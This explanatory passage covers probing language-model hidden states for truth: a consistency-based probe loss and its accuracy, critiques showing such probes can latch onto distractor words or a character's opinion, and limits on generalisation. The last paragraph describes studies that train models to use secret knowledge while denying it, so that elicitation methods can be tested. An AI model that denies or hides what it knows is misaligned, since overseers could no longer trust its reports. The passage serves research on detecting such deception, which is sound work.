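They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They recorded the model's hidden states for both and removed the average difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions, so that a probe could not simply detect the last word. They then trained a probe to give each statement a probability of being true. With p₁ for the "Yes" statement and p₂ for the "No" statement, the training minimised

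loss = [p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + [min(p₁, p₂)]²

The first part of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second part is small when one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. If p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25.

Across ten sets of questions, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs after a correction for favouring one answer. A probe trained with the right answers reached 83.7%. The first probe separates answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true, so the researchers used the answer key to decide that when they measured accuracy.

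Another test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA did not fall (82.1% before and 83.8% after), which suggests that the hidden states still contained the right answers when the output was wrong.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss is not specific to knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe could give p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two values always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is 0, the lowest possible value.

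The proof shows only that such probes could exist, so the researchers tested whether training would find them. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the probes instead separated the prompts perfectly by the added word.

In a more realistic version, the prompt said what a character called Alice thought of each review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. This is close to the human simulator's mistake, since the probes found what someone believes instead of what is true. However, the prompt strongly encouraged this by describing Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copied. With a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat her opinion emphatically to get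 a similarly clear result.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the weakness to an assumption in the method. The method removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, which is their wording, and assumes that the next most prominent difference is truth, but it may be something else.

A probe trained on right and wrong answers, like the one in *Inside-Out*, should not learn to detect a random word. But its training answers come from people, who can label only the cases they can judge. Truth and accepted belief agree in those cases, so we can't tell from the training which of them the probe has learned. The same problem arises with the AI in the vault.

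A probe may not detect truth in general. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to detect a model's errors and found that the probes generalized only between tasks that need similar skills. A probe that works on trivia therefore may not work on arithmetic.

More recently, *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between what probes can detect in a model and what the model can put into words. The study classified 920 requests by whether they need outside information, whether they need calculation, and whether they change something in the world, such as by making a booking. Probes on four models got all three right for 92.5% to 94.8% of the requests. The same models did substantially worse when they had to classify the requests in words.

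The probes also had an advantage here, because they were trained on 1,600 requests labelled with the researchers' categories, whereas the models were given only four examples. Some of the categories follow rules that are hard to guess. For example, "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even if the user plainly means to book one. The result shows that the hidden states contain the information needed for these distinctions, but the models' written answers may have been less accurate partly because the four examples did not convey the rules.

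To test any of these methods for honest report, researchers need a case where they know what the model is withholding. *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* creates such cases by training models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it when asked directly. Someone who doesn't know the secret then tries to uncover it through prompts or by examining the model's internal states. Methods that used the internal states improved on a simple baseline in every setting. This is encouraging, but the researchers trained the models to have both the secret and the denial, and a model that learned to withhold something through ordinary training might represent it differently.
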